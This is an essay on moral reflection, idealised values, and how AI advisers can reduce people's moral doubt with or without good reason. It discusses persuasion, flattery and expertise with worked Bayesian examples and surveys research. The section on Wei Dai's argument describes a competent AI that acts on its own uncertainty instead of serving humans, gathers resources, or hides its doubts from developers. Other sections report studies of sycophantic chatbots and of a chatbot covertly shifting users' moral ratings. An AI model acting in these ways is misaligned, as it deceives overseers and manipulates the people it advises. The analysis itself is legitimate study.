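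One possible test rejects an influence if the same method would have worked for any message. A pattern of pixels that could make someone believe anything would fail. But people's attachment to their home town would also fail, because most people would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there. The novel passes, because its effect depends on its content. The test therefore rejects some influences that people are happy with and allows some that they fear.

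Defining idealisation as whatever an idealised person would count as idealisation is circular, like defining the best voting system as the one people would choose if they voted under the best voting system. The person's approval of the process afterwards isn't enough either, since brainwashing could also produce it. Extra checks don't remove the problem, because there is no obvious point at which the checking would be complete. Ten copies of the person could spend a thousand years on each step of her reasoning, but a hundred copies could spend longer.

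### Can one adviser understand every life?

Some philosophers in the 1990s doubted that a fully informed version of a person could determine what is good for that person, as theories like Railton's require. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable.

The informed self has to compare the lives a person could lead, which may require knowing what each is like from the inside. *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's objection to two ways of gaining this knowledge. If the informed self lived the lives one after another and remembered them, it would know too much to experience the later ones as the actual person would. Someone who remembers a hundred careers can't approach the next with a beginner's excitement. If it instead forgot each life before starting another, it would judge them at different times and from different points of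 view, and it would need some further way to combine any judgements that conflicted.

Connie Rosati published two related objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that people may not care what their ideal adviser wants. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand how uncomfortable she makes them, but if she lacks empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may leave her unmoved. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them would love it.

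Rosati also objects that no single adviser could appreciate sufficiently different lives. Suppose someone must choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity. An ordinary person would already have to be one sort of person to appreciate the first life fully, and another sort to appreciate the second. An adviser who could become both sorts might have no stable personality left with which to prefer either life.

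Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require the adviser to know everything about the options. They might not apply to a theory that requires the adviser to know only as much as the person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* similarly objects that Sobel seems to require an adviser that never makes mistakes. People compare lives imperfectly all the time. One reader of the essay suggests that some pairs of lives may have no definite ranking, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

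These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory less definite. How much the woman can know depends on how far someone enhances her mind, and different enhancements might leave her with different preferences. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a fully informed self could reasonably want the actual person to want something only if it could reliably convey the information that person needed. If he is right, the galaxy-sized mind can't reasonably want you to want its mirrors. This condition would also exclude wishes at what Yudkowsky called long distance.

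### The same two arguments in opposite orders

A person's conclusions might depend on the path her reflection takes, even if she doesn't have an enormous mind. Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.49 that eating animals is wrong and is about to hear two arguments. One is that suffering is bad whoever suffers, so people need a very good reason to hurt a pig. The other is that duties come from agreements between those who can make and keep them, so people owe pigs nothing.

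If each argument always changed her odds by the same factor, the order would make no difference. Suppose the argument from suffering makes her odds that eating animals is wrong 10 times higher, and the argument from agreement makes them 10 times lower. Her odds start at 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, and return to 0.96 whichever argument comes first.

But people judge new arguments partly by what they have already accepted. Suppose she hears the argument from suffering first. Her odds that eating animals is wrong rise to about 9.6, a credence of 0.91, and she comes to think that any decent moral theory must protect creatures that can suffer. When she then hears the argument from agreement, she notices that it leaves out babies as well as pigs. She decides that if this is her opponents' best argument, she is probably right, so her odds double to about 19, a credence of 0.95.

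If she instead hears the argument from agreement first, her odds fall to about 0.096, and she comes to think that every duty needs a possible agreement behind it. The argument from suffering now seems to her an appeal to pity, with no reason why anyone owes the pig anything. She takes its weakness as a further sign that she is right, and her odds halve to about 0.048. She ends with a credence of 0.95 that eating animals is permissible.

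The figures are invented, but neither run requires her to get a fact wrong or break a rule of logic. In each, she tests an argument against principles she has thought about and accepts. She ends up equally confident in both, so she can't tell from her confidence whether she would have reached the same answer by another path.

Bayes' rule makes this clearer. Let "one answer" mean that every reasonable order leads to the same conclusion, and "several" mean that the conclusion depends on the order. After she ends up confident,

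P(one answer | confident) / P(several | confident) = [P(confident | one answer) / P(confident | several)] × [P(one answer) / P(several)].

If she would end up equally confident either way, the first fraction on the right is 1, and her confidence doesn't change the odds. Repeating the process would be much more informative. If each order were equally likely to lead her to either conclusion, the chance that ten independent runs would all agree is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%. A superintelligence might be able to estimate the results of many such runs, which is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by measuring spread. But the runs would not be fully independent if the same system chose the examples and wrote the arguments in all of them.

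An ideal reflector could learn what happened in the other run, but that wouldn't necessarily lead her to correct for the effect of order. If she thought both runs were equally good, she should probably go back to something close to her original doubt. But if she judges the other run by her new principles, she will think it went wrong at the first argument, and her counterpart will think the same about her run.

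The right interpretation of the two runs depends on what morality is. A realist will conclude that at least one run ended in error, and that the woman couldn't tell which from how sure she felt. An anti-realist may conclude that she had no single set of idealised values to find. Some anti-realists call a person's values under-defined when even all the facts about her beliefs and psychology don't determine a single set of values.

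Values can be under-defined to different degrees, and this often doesn't matter. The woman may have no definite idealised view about a remote ethical problem that will never affect what she does. It matters more if her idealised view about eating meat is under-defined, because she has to choose whether to eat it every day. Even if the system could perfectly predict each run of her reflection, it would still have to decide which run to follow, so more information about her mind wouldn't solve the problem.

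### Disagreement within a person and between people

If the woman's two runs disagree, a CEV system can't identify what she would want. It could do so in an ordinary disagreement between neighbours. Suppose she would reject meat however she reflected, while her neighbour would always accept it. Each would have definite idealised values on the question, and a helper could serve both until their wishes conflicted. A CEV system would find no coherence between the two, but it could identify what each wanted.

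Philosophers have studied both kinds of disagreement by modelling reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) describe someone who thinks we should maximise average well-being, then hears that eugenics could achieve this. She finds eugenics plainly wrong. She could ignore that intuition, set the case aside for later, change the principle, or change how closely a case must match the principle before it applies. Two people with the same beliefs could choose differently here and reach different conclusions, even if both follow the method correctly.

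To see how much such choices matter, Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated agents who each reflected alone. They designed the model to help the method succeed and guaranteed that every agent would reach an equilibrium, but the agents still tended to diverge. Giving them the same intuitions, starting principles or ways of handling conflicts limited the divergence, but even extensive help of this kind didn't always prevent it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities agree, it is partly because their members influence each other. Yudkowsky's hope that people would have "grown up farther together" relies on this kind of influence. The resulting agreement could still be valuable, but it wouldn't show that each person would have reached the same values alone.

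In another model, by Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun, agents have access to all the relevant claims from the start. In simulations, agents could reach a fully satisfactory equilibrium from 13,621 starting points. From 10,440 of these, or about 77%, they could reach only one. There were 2,444 pairs of agents who started with different commitments and each had exactly one such equilibrium, but only 648 of these pairs, or about 27%, had the same one. The simulations used small sets of randomly generated arguments, so the percentages don't measure how often people would agree about meat. But they show that a process can lead most individuals to a single answer and still leave most pairs with different answers.

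In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, doubt that people share a hidden moral goal. They borrow the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that real moralities are "thick", meaning full of detail specific to a culture. On this view, people don't experience their morality as a universal core with local customs added, and breaking a local rule can feel just as bad as breaking one that every culture shares. Any morality that could please everyone would have to leave out most of this detail. They object that CEV treats moral disagreement as if it always came from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's best selves would reject.

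This is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, who wanted the system to hold back where people's extrapolated wishes differ and took seriously the possibility that most people would turn out selfish. But Leibo and colleagues also argue that no single way of reasoning is accepted by everyone, which is harder for CEV to accommodate. Many communities, for example, refuse to base decisions on long chains of hypothetical steps, because such chains often fail and make it easy for people to argue for what suits them. Others think this refusal is timid. If people disagree about what thinking better means, a system can't improve everyone's thinking without taking sides.

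Leibo and colleagues would rather ask how people can live together when they disagree. They emphasise laws, courts and other ways of settling conflicts, and the need to keep the losing side involved in society. They admit that a community's sense of what is appropriate can be terrible, citing slavery as one example. Someone raised in a slave-owning society might badly need help to see past its standards, even if no standard is shared by all societies.

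### Can a system avoid choosing?

CEV handles disagreement by acting only where idealised values overlap. This is still useful, because almost every plausible version of the woman would oppose torturing cats for fun, and people who can't agree on the best voting system can still reject one that would make everybody lose. If her idealised selves differ about finer points, she might reasonably prefer a world that any of them would create to one based on her present ignorance.

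But someone has to decide which selves belong in the group and how much agreement is enough. If the group includes every self that a drug or a clever novel could produce, there may be no overlap, whereas there will be a great deal if it includes only selves who think like the designers. If the woman would reject meat in 70% of her runs, the system could act on that conclusion under a two-thirds rule but not under a 90% rule. Where there is too little overlap, the system leaves things as they are, so the animals stay on the farms, though this may seem neutral to people who disagree about farming.

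A system could instead average the results of the different procedures. Suppose the woman would accept meat after a long debate or after months of solitary reading, but would reject it after visiting farms. If each procedure counts once, rejection gets a third of the weight. If the designers count visits to hens, pigs and fish as separate procedures, and each would lead her to reject meat, rejection gets three-fifths, even though nothing about her has changed. The designers also need a common scale for comparing what matters to her different idealised selves, a difficulty critics also raise about expected choiceworthiness. And the average might be a compromise that none of those selves would accept.

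The remaining option is to let the woman choose her own procedure. This respects her more than the other options do, and it fits the idea that her values should come from her. But her preferences about procedures may be as unsettled as her preferences about meat. She might choose debate on Monday and farm visits on Tuesday because of the weather or something she had just read. She may also choose badly. Some people would pick a procedure that fixed their present beliefs early and protected them from inconvenient facts. If the system overrules them because they would choose differently after more reflection, the circularity returns, since it must already have chosen a procedure for that reflection.

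Her choice would also let some of her wishes overrule others, as Yudkowsky did when he put Fred's wish to be free of hatred above the hatred itself. Both are desires, and a subjectivist has to explain why the one about Fred's own mind should win. A similar question arises if she wants her values to be perfectly consistent but would have to give up something she loves to make them so. She could decide that she would rather keep what she loves.

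Idealising a person in small steps, as Yudkowsky suggested, would avoid a leap to a mind she can't understand. But her final values could still depend on the early steps, because those can change which of her conflicting desires has more influence over the later ones.

### Finding values and making them

It is also strange to always wait for an idealised self to decide. Suppose the woman believes something is good if she would think it good with full information. Once she has full information, she asks whether pleasure is good. Her theory says this depends on whether she now thinks it is, but she tries to settle what she thinks by working out whether pleasure is good, which returns her to the same question. She can escape this circle only by making up her mind. The problem is that she has been passive, treating her values as something to look up when at some point she has to commit herself.

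Some philosophers conclude that people must partly create their values. They think people can still go wrong, for example by mistaking a robot for a real puppy or by acting against what they care about most. But they deny that an idealised self has automatic authority. On their view, someone who fears that ideal reflection would turn him into a villain like Voldemort doesn't have to obey that version of himself. He can treat it as one adviser among many and accept its advice on some subjects but not others. These philosophers admit that they can't fully explain how creating a value differs from picking one at random, though people who commit themselves in this way usually care a great deal which option they choose.

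On this view, the woman will have to make some commitments while she reflects, as well as at the end. She may have to decide whether to trust the novel, how much weight to give a strong intuition, and when she has heard enough. More time and intelligence would help her see what each choice involved, but she might feel just as unsure which to make.

Following reflection wherever it leads can seem the safest choice, and the reasoning for it works fairly well for someone whose credences are 0.51 and 0.49. If good procedures converge, she gains by following them, and if they don't, it may seem that no answer is better than any other, so she has nothing to lose. The reasoning works less well for someone who has thought about animals for years and built her life around protecting them. If there is no moral fact she has missed, and some reasonable runs of reflection would turn her against this work,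 she could lose something she deeply values by following one of them. She may want to protect that commitment while staying open about much else, although doing so would also make it harder to correct if she is mistaken about animals.

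## Does having fewer moral doubts mean having better values?

The woman became 95% confident that eating animals is wrong in one run of her reflection, and 95% confident that it is permissible in the other. Her doubt fell by the same amount both times, but if the question has a right answer, one run left her confident in the wrong one. A person can therefore lose her doubts without getting better values. Losing them may still be a sign that her values have improved, but how good a sign depends on what removed them.

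### The persuader and the expert

An invented example, with numbers that come from no published study, helps to separate how sure someone is from how accurate she is. A person divides her credence among three moral views, A, B and C, exactly one of which is right. She gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Entropy, a measure from information theory, can represent how much doubt she has. To find it, multiply each credence by the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that credence, and add the results:

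0.5 × log2(1/0.5) + 0.3 × log2(1/0.3) + 0.2 × log2(1/0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits.

The entropy would be 0 if she were certain of one view and about 1.58 if she gave every view equal credence, so she is very unsure.

Entropy doesn't depend on which view is right, so we need another measure for accuracy, such as logarithmic loss. This is log2(1/p), where p is her credence in the right view. The loss is 0 if she is certain of the right view, 1 bit if she gives it 0.5, and about 5 bits if she gives it 0.03. She can't calculate her actual loss because she doesn't know which view is right, but she can calculate her expected loss by weighting the three possible losses by her starting credences. Before she takes any advice, her expected loss equals her entropy, 1.49 bits.

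Now suppose she talks to a persuader, which brings everyone round to A whatever the truth is. It leaves her with credences of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Her entropy falls to about 0.56 bits, but the expected loss, still judged by her starting credences, rises:

0.5 × log2(1/0.90) + 0.3 × log2(1/0.07) + 0.2 × log2(1/0.03) ≈ 2.24 bits.

Suppose she instead talks to an expert that names the right view 90% of the time and each wrong view 5% of the time. She knows these figures and updates by Bayes' rule. Her credence in the view it names rises to about 0.95 if that view is A, 0.89 if it is B, and 0.82 if it is C. Averaged over the expert's possible answers, her entropy and her expected loss both fall to about 0.54 bits.

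She feels about equally sure in both cases, but her expected loss is roughly four times as high with the persuader. She couldn't tell from a good result which adviser she had met. If A is right, the persuader leaves her with a loss of only 0.15 bits, while the expert, which sometimes makes mistakes, leaves her with 0.41 on average. By her own starting credences, the persuader had a 50% chance of making her confident of the truth by luck.

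The comparison depends on those credences. If she had given A only 0.5 when the evidence for it was overwhelming, the persuader would have helped her.

### Why she can't expect to move towards A

If she knew in advance that the persuader would leave her 90% confident in A, she should find that strange. Any good reason to expect that she will rightly be 90% confident tomorrow is a reason to be 90% confident today. Let e stand for each thing an adviser might say. Her average credence in A after the conversation, weighted by how likely she thinks each e is, must be

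Σ P(e) × P(A | e) = Σ P(A and e) = P(A).

She thinks the expert has a 47.5% chance of naming A, a 30.5% chance of naming B and a 22% chance of naming C. Her credence in A would become about 0.947 if it named A, 0.082 if it named B and 0.114 if it named C. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5, her starting credence. So she can expect to become more confident in one of the three, but she can't expect her credence in A to rise on average.

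*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, explains that a likely small rise in credence has to be balanced by an unlikely large fall. Suppose the woman who eats meat thinks there is a 90% chance that visiting a farm would raise her credence that eating animals is wrong from 0.49 to 0.52. She must then think that in the other 10% of cases the visit would lower it to 0.22 on average. If she would take a cruel farm as proof that farming is wrong, and a kind one as proof that even farmers know animals matter, she has already made up her mind and the visit can't teach her anything. Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of many people accused of witchcraft, saw the same mistake in their trials, where anything the accused said or did counted as proof of guilt.

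The persuader would say the same things whichever view was right, so someone who knew this would not change her credences. It succeeds only because the person it persuades treats its words as evidence.

This rule limits her own expectations, but not those of someone who already knows the answer. If A is right, the expert will probably name it, and her credence in A will rise to about 0.86 on average. A superintelligence that had worked out the answer could therefore predict which way honest evidence would move her, and being able to predict this wouldn't show that it was manipulating her.

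Patterns over many questions can be more revealing. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models' reasoning merely strengthens their first opinions. A second model estimated the credence each model expressed in a claim before and after reasoning, and the researchers fitted a straight line:

change in credence = β1 × starting credence + β0.

If the models updated properly, β1 should be close to 0. Suppose claims that start at 0.7 end at 0.8 on average, while claims that start at 0.3 end at 0.2. Then β1 is 0.5, and reasoning has mostly pushed the model further in the direction it already leaned. He and colleagues found this pattern in many models, including on value-laden questions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. On questions with known answers, such as forecasts, a stronger pattern was associated with lower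 accuracy. We don't have known answers to the moral questions, so we can only guess that the pattern is associated with lower accuracy there too.

### How doubt can fall without improvement

An adviser can make someone overconfident more subtly than the persuader does, without saying anything false, by choosing which arguments she hears. Suppose there are five good arguments against eating meat and five equally good arguments for it, and each one doubles the woman's odds in its direction. Hearing all ten would leave her credence at 0.49, but hearing only the five against would multiply her odds by 32 and raise her credence to about 0.97. She could check each of the five and find nothing wrong, because her mistake would be treating them as a fair sample of the arguments.

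Deference is another way to lose doubt. It isn't always a mistake, since even the expert only names a view and the person takes its word. But she has to know how far to trust it, because an adviser that is right more often than not can still do harm if she trusts it too much. Suppose the expert names the right view only 60% of the time and each wrong view 20% of the time, while she still believes the old figures. Its advice would still be much better than guessing, and she would feel almost as sure as before, with an average entropy of about 0.58 bits. But her expected loss would be about 1.72 bits, worse than the 1.49 bits without any advice.

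A person can test a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained when the forecaster said it would. Building such a record for a moral adviser is much harder. In a podcast on whether to hand the most important decisions to AI, Forethought discusses whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to judge philosophy beyond one's own level.

A person may also lose her doubt by becoming more consistent. Imagine someone in a slave-owning society who believes that all human beings have equal worth, that slaves are human beings, and that it is acceptable for her family to own them. She feels torn, and an adviser helps her find the conflict and give up whichever belief she holds most weakly. If she has grown up hearing that slaves are not fully human, that may be her belief that they are human beings. Giving it up would make her beliefs consistent but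 her values worse. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about AI in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought. Reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more coherent, so a system with the wrong starting points may stay wrong.

Finding an inconsistency should often make people less sure. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in one moral principle and 0.6 in another, and treats them as independent. She gives 0.28 to only the first being true, 0.18 to only the second being true, and 0.12 to neither being true. If she then learns that they can't both be true, she can remove that possibility and rescale the rest to about 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. Her confidence should therefore fall from 0.7 to about 0.48 in the first principle, and from 0.6 to about 0.31 in the second. If she simply drops the weaker principle and keeps the stronger, she will have less doubt than the discovery warrants.

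Flattery can be hard to notice because the person partly causes it herself. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine someone who tells a chatbot which hypothesis she favours and receives examples that would be likely if that hypothesis were true. She reasons perfectly, but wrongly assumes that the examples come from the world rather than from her own guess. She therefore becomes more confident in her guess without getting any closer to the truth. If people voice hypotheses in proportion to their credence in them, the average credence across all of them doesn't change, because people who guessed differently shift in opposite directions. In an experiment Batista and Griffiths ran, 5.9% of people who used an ordinary chatbot discovered a hidden rule about numbers, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule.

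We can add a flatterer like this to the example of the three views. The person voices A, B or C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The flatterer then names the view she voiced 90% of the time and each other view 5% of the time. She mistakes the flatterer for the expert, so her average entropy falls to 0.54 bits, as it would with the expert, but her expected loss rises to about 2.74 bits, which is even worse than with the persuader. Her average credence in A is still 0.5, so we couldn't detect the flatterer with the rule about expected evidence, even though the flatterer teaches her nothing.

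*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that sometimes responds impartially and sometimes says whatever, true or false, will most increase the user's confidence in the view she has just expressed. A user who wrongly assumes the chatbot is always impartial can become almost certain of something false, even if she makes no other errors in her reasoning.

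An adviser that moves towards a person's opinion may be responding to evidence rather than flattering her. If the woman says she has worked with pigs for twenty years, a good adviser should treat her opinion about what upsets them as evidence. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a way to measure flattery in language models that separates it from this kind of reasonable response and doesn't require knowing the right answer.

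### When certainty is progress

Still, doubt is not always better than certainty. Most people today are practically certain that slavery is wrong. If someone thought there was a 30% chance that it is permissible, we would think she had failed to understand something. If an adviser then removed her doubt, we would think the adviser had helped her.

Some defenders of slavery in the United States also lost their doubts and became worse. In the country's early years, many defenders called slavery a necessary evil. In 1837, Senator John C. Calhoun told the Senate that it was "a positive good". He had lost the uneasiness that many earlier defenders felt, but he could be so confident only by giving very little weight to what enslaved people said about their own lives. The abolitionists were just as sure of themselves, but they had much better reasons. They listened to people who had been enslaved,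 and they applied principles that their opponents already accepted when the victims were white.

Doubt can also be an excuse not to act. A slave owner who was 90% sure that slavery was wrong could say that the question needed more study, and keep his slaves while he studied it. He could always find another argument to consider. If an adviser made him certain, he would lose this excuse, and the people he owned might go free years earlier.

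But he didn't need to be certain. If he weighed how wrong slavery would be against what he would lose by ending it, a 90% credence that it was wrong was far more than enough reason to end it. The adviser could have explained this and left his credence where it was. Similarly, the woman's 49% credence that eating animals is gravely wrong was already enough to make her give up meat, based on the calculation of expected choiceworthiness. A superintelligence might do more good by helping people act well while they are still unsure than by making them surer.

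### How a superintelligence could add to people's doubts

An honest adviser may well increase someone's doubt. Suppose the person who met the persuader, and now has credences of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, then consults the expert, which names B. If she updates properly, her credences become about 0.41, 0.58 and 0.01, and her entropy almost doubles, from 0.56 to 1.07 bits. She should be glad she asked, although she will probably feel worse.

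When the list of moral views is fixed, good evidence reduces doubt on average, though it sometimes increases it. But a superintelligence could also add views to the list. Suppose it describes a fourth view that nobody had thought of, and she gives it a credence of 0.4. If she shrinks her credences of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 in proportion to make room, her doubt more than doubles, with entropy rising to about 1.31 bits. If the fourth view is right, her beliefs have still improved greatly, because her loss has fallen from infinity, when she gave the truth no credence, to about 1.3 bits.

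New arguments might also weaken the reasons people have for views they already hold. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that start from the origins of human morality. Evolution favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were true, so perhaps we shouldn't trust them. For example, people love their own children far more than strangers' children, and evolution would have produced this preference whatever strangers' children were really worth. Dale and Saad note that following such arguments would drastically change human values. A superintelligence might find a flaw that defeats them all, or it might find much stronger versions, and someone who asked it for help could then end up doubting things that had seemed too obvious to question.

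A superintelligence could also raise new questions. If it discovered exactly what hens feel, that might settle most of the woman's doubts about eggs but also suggest that insects feel something, leaving her less sure how to live even though she knew more.

### What accuracy means without moral facts

The example of the three views assumes that exactly one of them is right. A moral realist can accept this, because she thinks the loss is real even though nobody can measure it, and the only difficulty is finding the answer. Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that people could, at least in principle, create AIs capable of answering important moral questions correctly. One reason is that people seem to know many things they can't check by observation, even though evolution shaped them to reproduce and not to do philosophy, and AI developers could aim at philosophical ability more directly.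 This is a good argument if people do have such knowledge, but whether they have moral knowledge is part of the dispute.

For an idealising subjectivist, a person's moral belief is accurate if their idealised self would hold it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks an AI would find it easier to reach accurate beliefs in this sense, since what people would care about in other circumstances can be checked. That works only if all reasonable ways of reflecting lead the person to the same conclusions.

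Suppose the woman would reject meat in 70% of her reasonable runs of reflection and accept it in the other 30%. If we pick one run at random and treat its result as the right answer, a credence of 0.7 in rejecting meat gives her an expected loss of about 0.88 bits. An adviser who raises her credence to 0.95 raises that loss to about 1.35 bits. A credence of 0.7 is the best she can do, even with more evidence about her mind. Some doubt is accurate here, and an adviser who removed it would be misleading her about herself.

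We also have to judge her accuracy against the mind she had before the conversation, as with the pill that makes someone approve of murder. Otherwise the persuader would make her more accurate simply by making her more confident.

According to other anti-realists, where a person's commitments leave a question open, there may be nothing for her to be accurate about. Logarithmic loss then has no meaning, because there is no right view whose credence it could score. She might feel exactly the same as someone who is ignorant of a fact, but she needs help deciding between two ways of living rather than more evidence.

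The persuader could still wrong her by letting her think she had discovered something when it had made a choice for her. She might have chosen differently if she had understood this. Anti-realists can object to that without believing in moral facts. They can also say that she got the facts about farms wrong, or that her new view conflicts with things she cares about more.

A person who doesn't know which of these theories is true still has a reason to worry about accuracy. False confidence could lead her to do something terrible if there is a right answer, while she will probably lose only some time and a little peace of mind by keeping some doubt if there isn't.

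### Should the adviser be certain?

The superintelligence may also have reasons for doubt, and this could make it less willing to serve the person it advises. Dai (2025) argues that its doubt and its willingness to serve are connected in *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, a short post from 27 December 2025. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* describes Wei Dai as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and his long involvement in AI safety.

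Dai starts from the fact that philosophers still disagree about what values are. The arguments for every theory are flawed or inconclusive, so anyone who understands the subject, human or AI, should currently be confused or uncertain about it. Many of the plausible theories give an AI some reason not to do what humans want. If moral realism is true, the AI should probably follow the moral facts when they conflict with human wishes. If an agent's real values are those it would reach on reflection, the AI's real values may not match anyone else's. An AI that thinks either view might be true can't be completely sure that it ought to be aligned with humans.

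Dai thinks a competent person in this position would try to keep her options open by gathering resources useful for almost any goal, avoiding possible moral catastrophes, and waiting until someone had solved moral philosophy. A competent AI would have similar reasons to act on its own uncertainty instead of blindly serving people.

Developers who train an AI to be aligned might therefore discourage it from thinking clearly about ethics. Dai suggests that the AI might adopt a strong form of anti-realism, because this fits best with being sure that it should serve humans. It might say that it is uncertain about the nature of values but never apply this uncertainty to its own values. Or it might realise that it shouldn't be so certain, and hide this from its developers. Dai presents the argument as a recent thought, and says he is still unsure how much it should change his mind.

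If he is right, the woman has to be careful in interpreting her adviser's confidence. An adviser that sounds sure about the foundations of ethics may have solved a problem no one else has solved, or it may have been trained not to raise doubts. An honest adviser that was still uncertain would tell her so, and it would be odd if she then left the conversation much surer than the adviser was.

The argument is weaker if we apply it to every moral question. Someone can be very unsure what makes slavery wrong and still be practically certain that it is wrong, because almost every serious theory implies this. Doubt about the nature of values matters most for questions where theories disagree. Eating meat is probably one of them, since some theories base duties on suffering and others on agreement.

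Developers might also avoid the conflict by dividing the work. One system could do philosophical research without acting on its conclusions, another could help people make plans, and simpler tools could carry out instructions. Dai explicitly assumes an AI whose philosophical beliefs can influence its motives, which he thinks is the case now and will be for the foreseeable future. Dividing the work might remove this influence, but people reading the research would still have to decide whether to believe it.

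Dai's claim is about what a competent agent should believe now. A superintelligence might solve the problem and be justifiably certain. But Dai has warned, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, that AIs may improve faster at convincing people of philosophical claims than at finding true ones. Training works best with huge amounts of data or with quick, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy has neither. A system could then convince everyone that it had solved ethics when it had not.

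### How could someone tell whether her doubt fell for good reason?

The woman can't check her new view against the moral facts, so she has to examine how she came to hold it. The simplest step is to ask other advisers. If one expert with the 90% record names A, a person who started out 50% confident in A should become about 94.7% confident. If a second expert errs independently of the first and also names A, her confidence should rise to about 99.7%. But if the second expert is a copy of the first, its agreement adds no evidence, so she should stay at 94.7%. Two AI systems with different names may be much closer to copies than they seem if their developers trained them on mostly the same writing and rewarded them for similar answers.

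She should question each adviser separately and not tell it what answer she hopes for. She could also have a neighbour who leans towards the opposite view ask it the same question. Dai wonders whether AIs will give very different philosophical answers to different people, and this would be a way to find out. If the adviser tells the woman that eating meat is wrong and tells her neighbour that it is fine, it is probably telling at least one of them what they want to hear, unless they gave it different evidence.

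She should also hear the strongest argument against her new view, preferably from an adviser defending the opposite view, and be able to explain it well enough that people who believe it would accept her version. If she expects that hearing it would make her less sure, she should become less sure now, under the rule about expected evidence.

It may be hard to know when she has heard enough. Dai describes the arguments about a philosophical problem, and the successive replies to them, as a tree that grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it people must explore to solve the problem. If every claim had three replies, the tenth level alone would contain 59,049 replies. Dai adds that philosophers who have read the same part of the tree can still disagree about the right conclusion. Somebody has to choose which branches she sees, and this should not always be the adviser who wants to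 convince her.

A superintelligence might also be so persuasive that this test fails. Suppose one system makes her 95% confident that eating meat is wrong, a rival then makes her 95% confident that it is fine, and an hour later the first system changes her mind back. She has learned a lot about how easily they can persuade her but very little about whether eating meat is wrong. She should probably return to roughly her original credence and stop letting either system try to persuade her this way.

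Agreement between different methods of reasoning would be stronger evidence. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman in which developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, for example, while another might favor simple theories. The developers would test the methods on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the systems that used the most successful methods about morality. If very different methods gave similar moral answers, this would be some evidence that the answers were correct.

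The plan assumes that the methods that work for forecasting also work for ethics, and Bentham's Bulldog admits that they might not. Reaching the right moral view may require starting from the right intuitions, which skill at forecasting doesn't provide. The systems could also agree because their developers had removed the ones that reached strange conclusions. Forethought's podcast discusses the danger that people might select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them, and so lock in something mediocre. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence if nobody removed the systems that disagreed. The path of someone's reflection can also affect where it ends, so the woman would learn more if the systems had considered the arguments in different orders.

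Certainty that slavery is wrong does well on these tests. Utilitarians, Kantians and followers of many religions condemn slavery for different reasons, and anyone can read Calhoun's defense of it and remain unpersuaded. Certainty about eating meat currently does much worse, because careful people who know the arguments still disagree. If a superintelligence left the woman as sure about eating meat as she is about slavery, it should be able to show her what those people had missed, and she should be able to show them too and see whether they change their minds.

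## What do today's AI systems do to people's moral views and confidence?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so we can't observe how one would affect the woman's views. But people already talk to chatbots about right and wrong, and researchers have measured some of the effects. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people's judgements, even though the advice was inconsistent and people knew it came from a chatbot. In later experiments, people had whole conversations with chatbots, and a few of these experiments also measured how sure people were of their views.

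### Five minutes with an ethics coach

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. For each scenario, they rated the behavior from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the scenario, and in the other four, for comparison, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated the scenarios once more.

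Participants did not know that the chatbot was trying to change their ratings in the moral rounds. Its instructions were to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5, and at exactly 5 it picked a direction at random. To make people stricter, it brought up irreversible harm or the duties that come with a job. To make them more lenient, it brought up good motives, difficult circumstances and the chance to put things right. It mostly asked questions and never revealed which way it was pushing. Its instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach whose goal was to make the rating "more justified and more reflective".

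The chatbot moved people's ratings in both directions. Among the 26 participants whom it pushed both ways, average ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 for scenarios it tried to make look worse and fell from 7.49 to 7.10 for scenarios it tried to excuse. Teng and colleagues report a Cohen's d, which divides the change by a measure of how much the scores vary, of 1.58 for the stricter direction and 0.74 for the lenient one. Researchers usually call values above 0.8 large. Ratings in the comparison rounds hardly changed.

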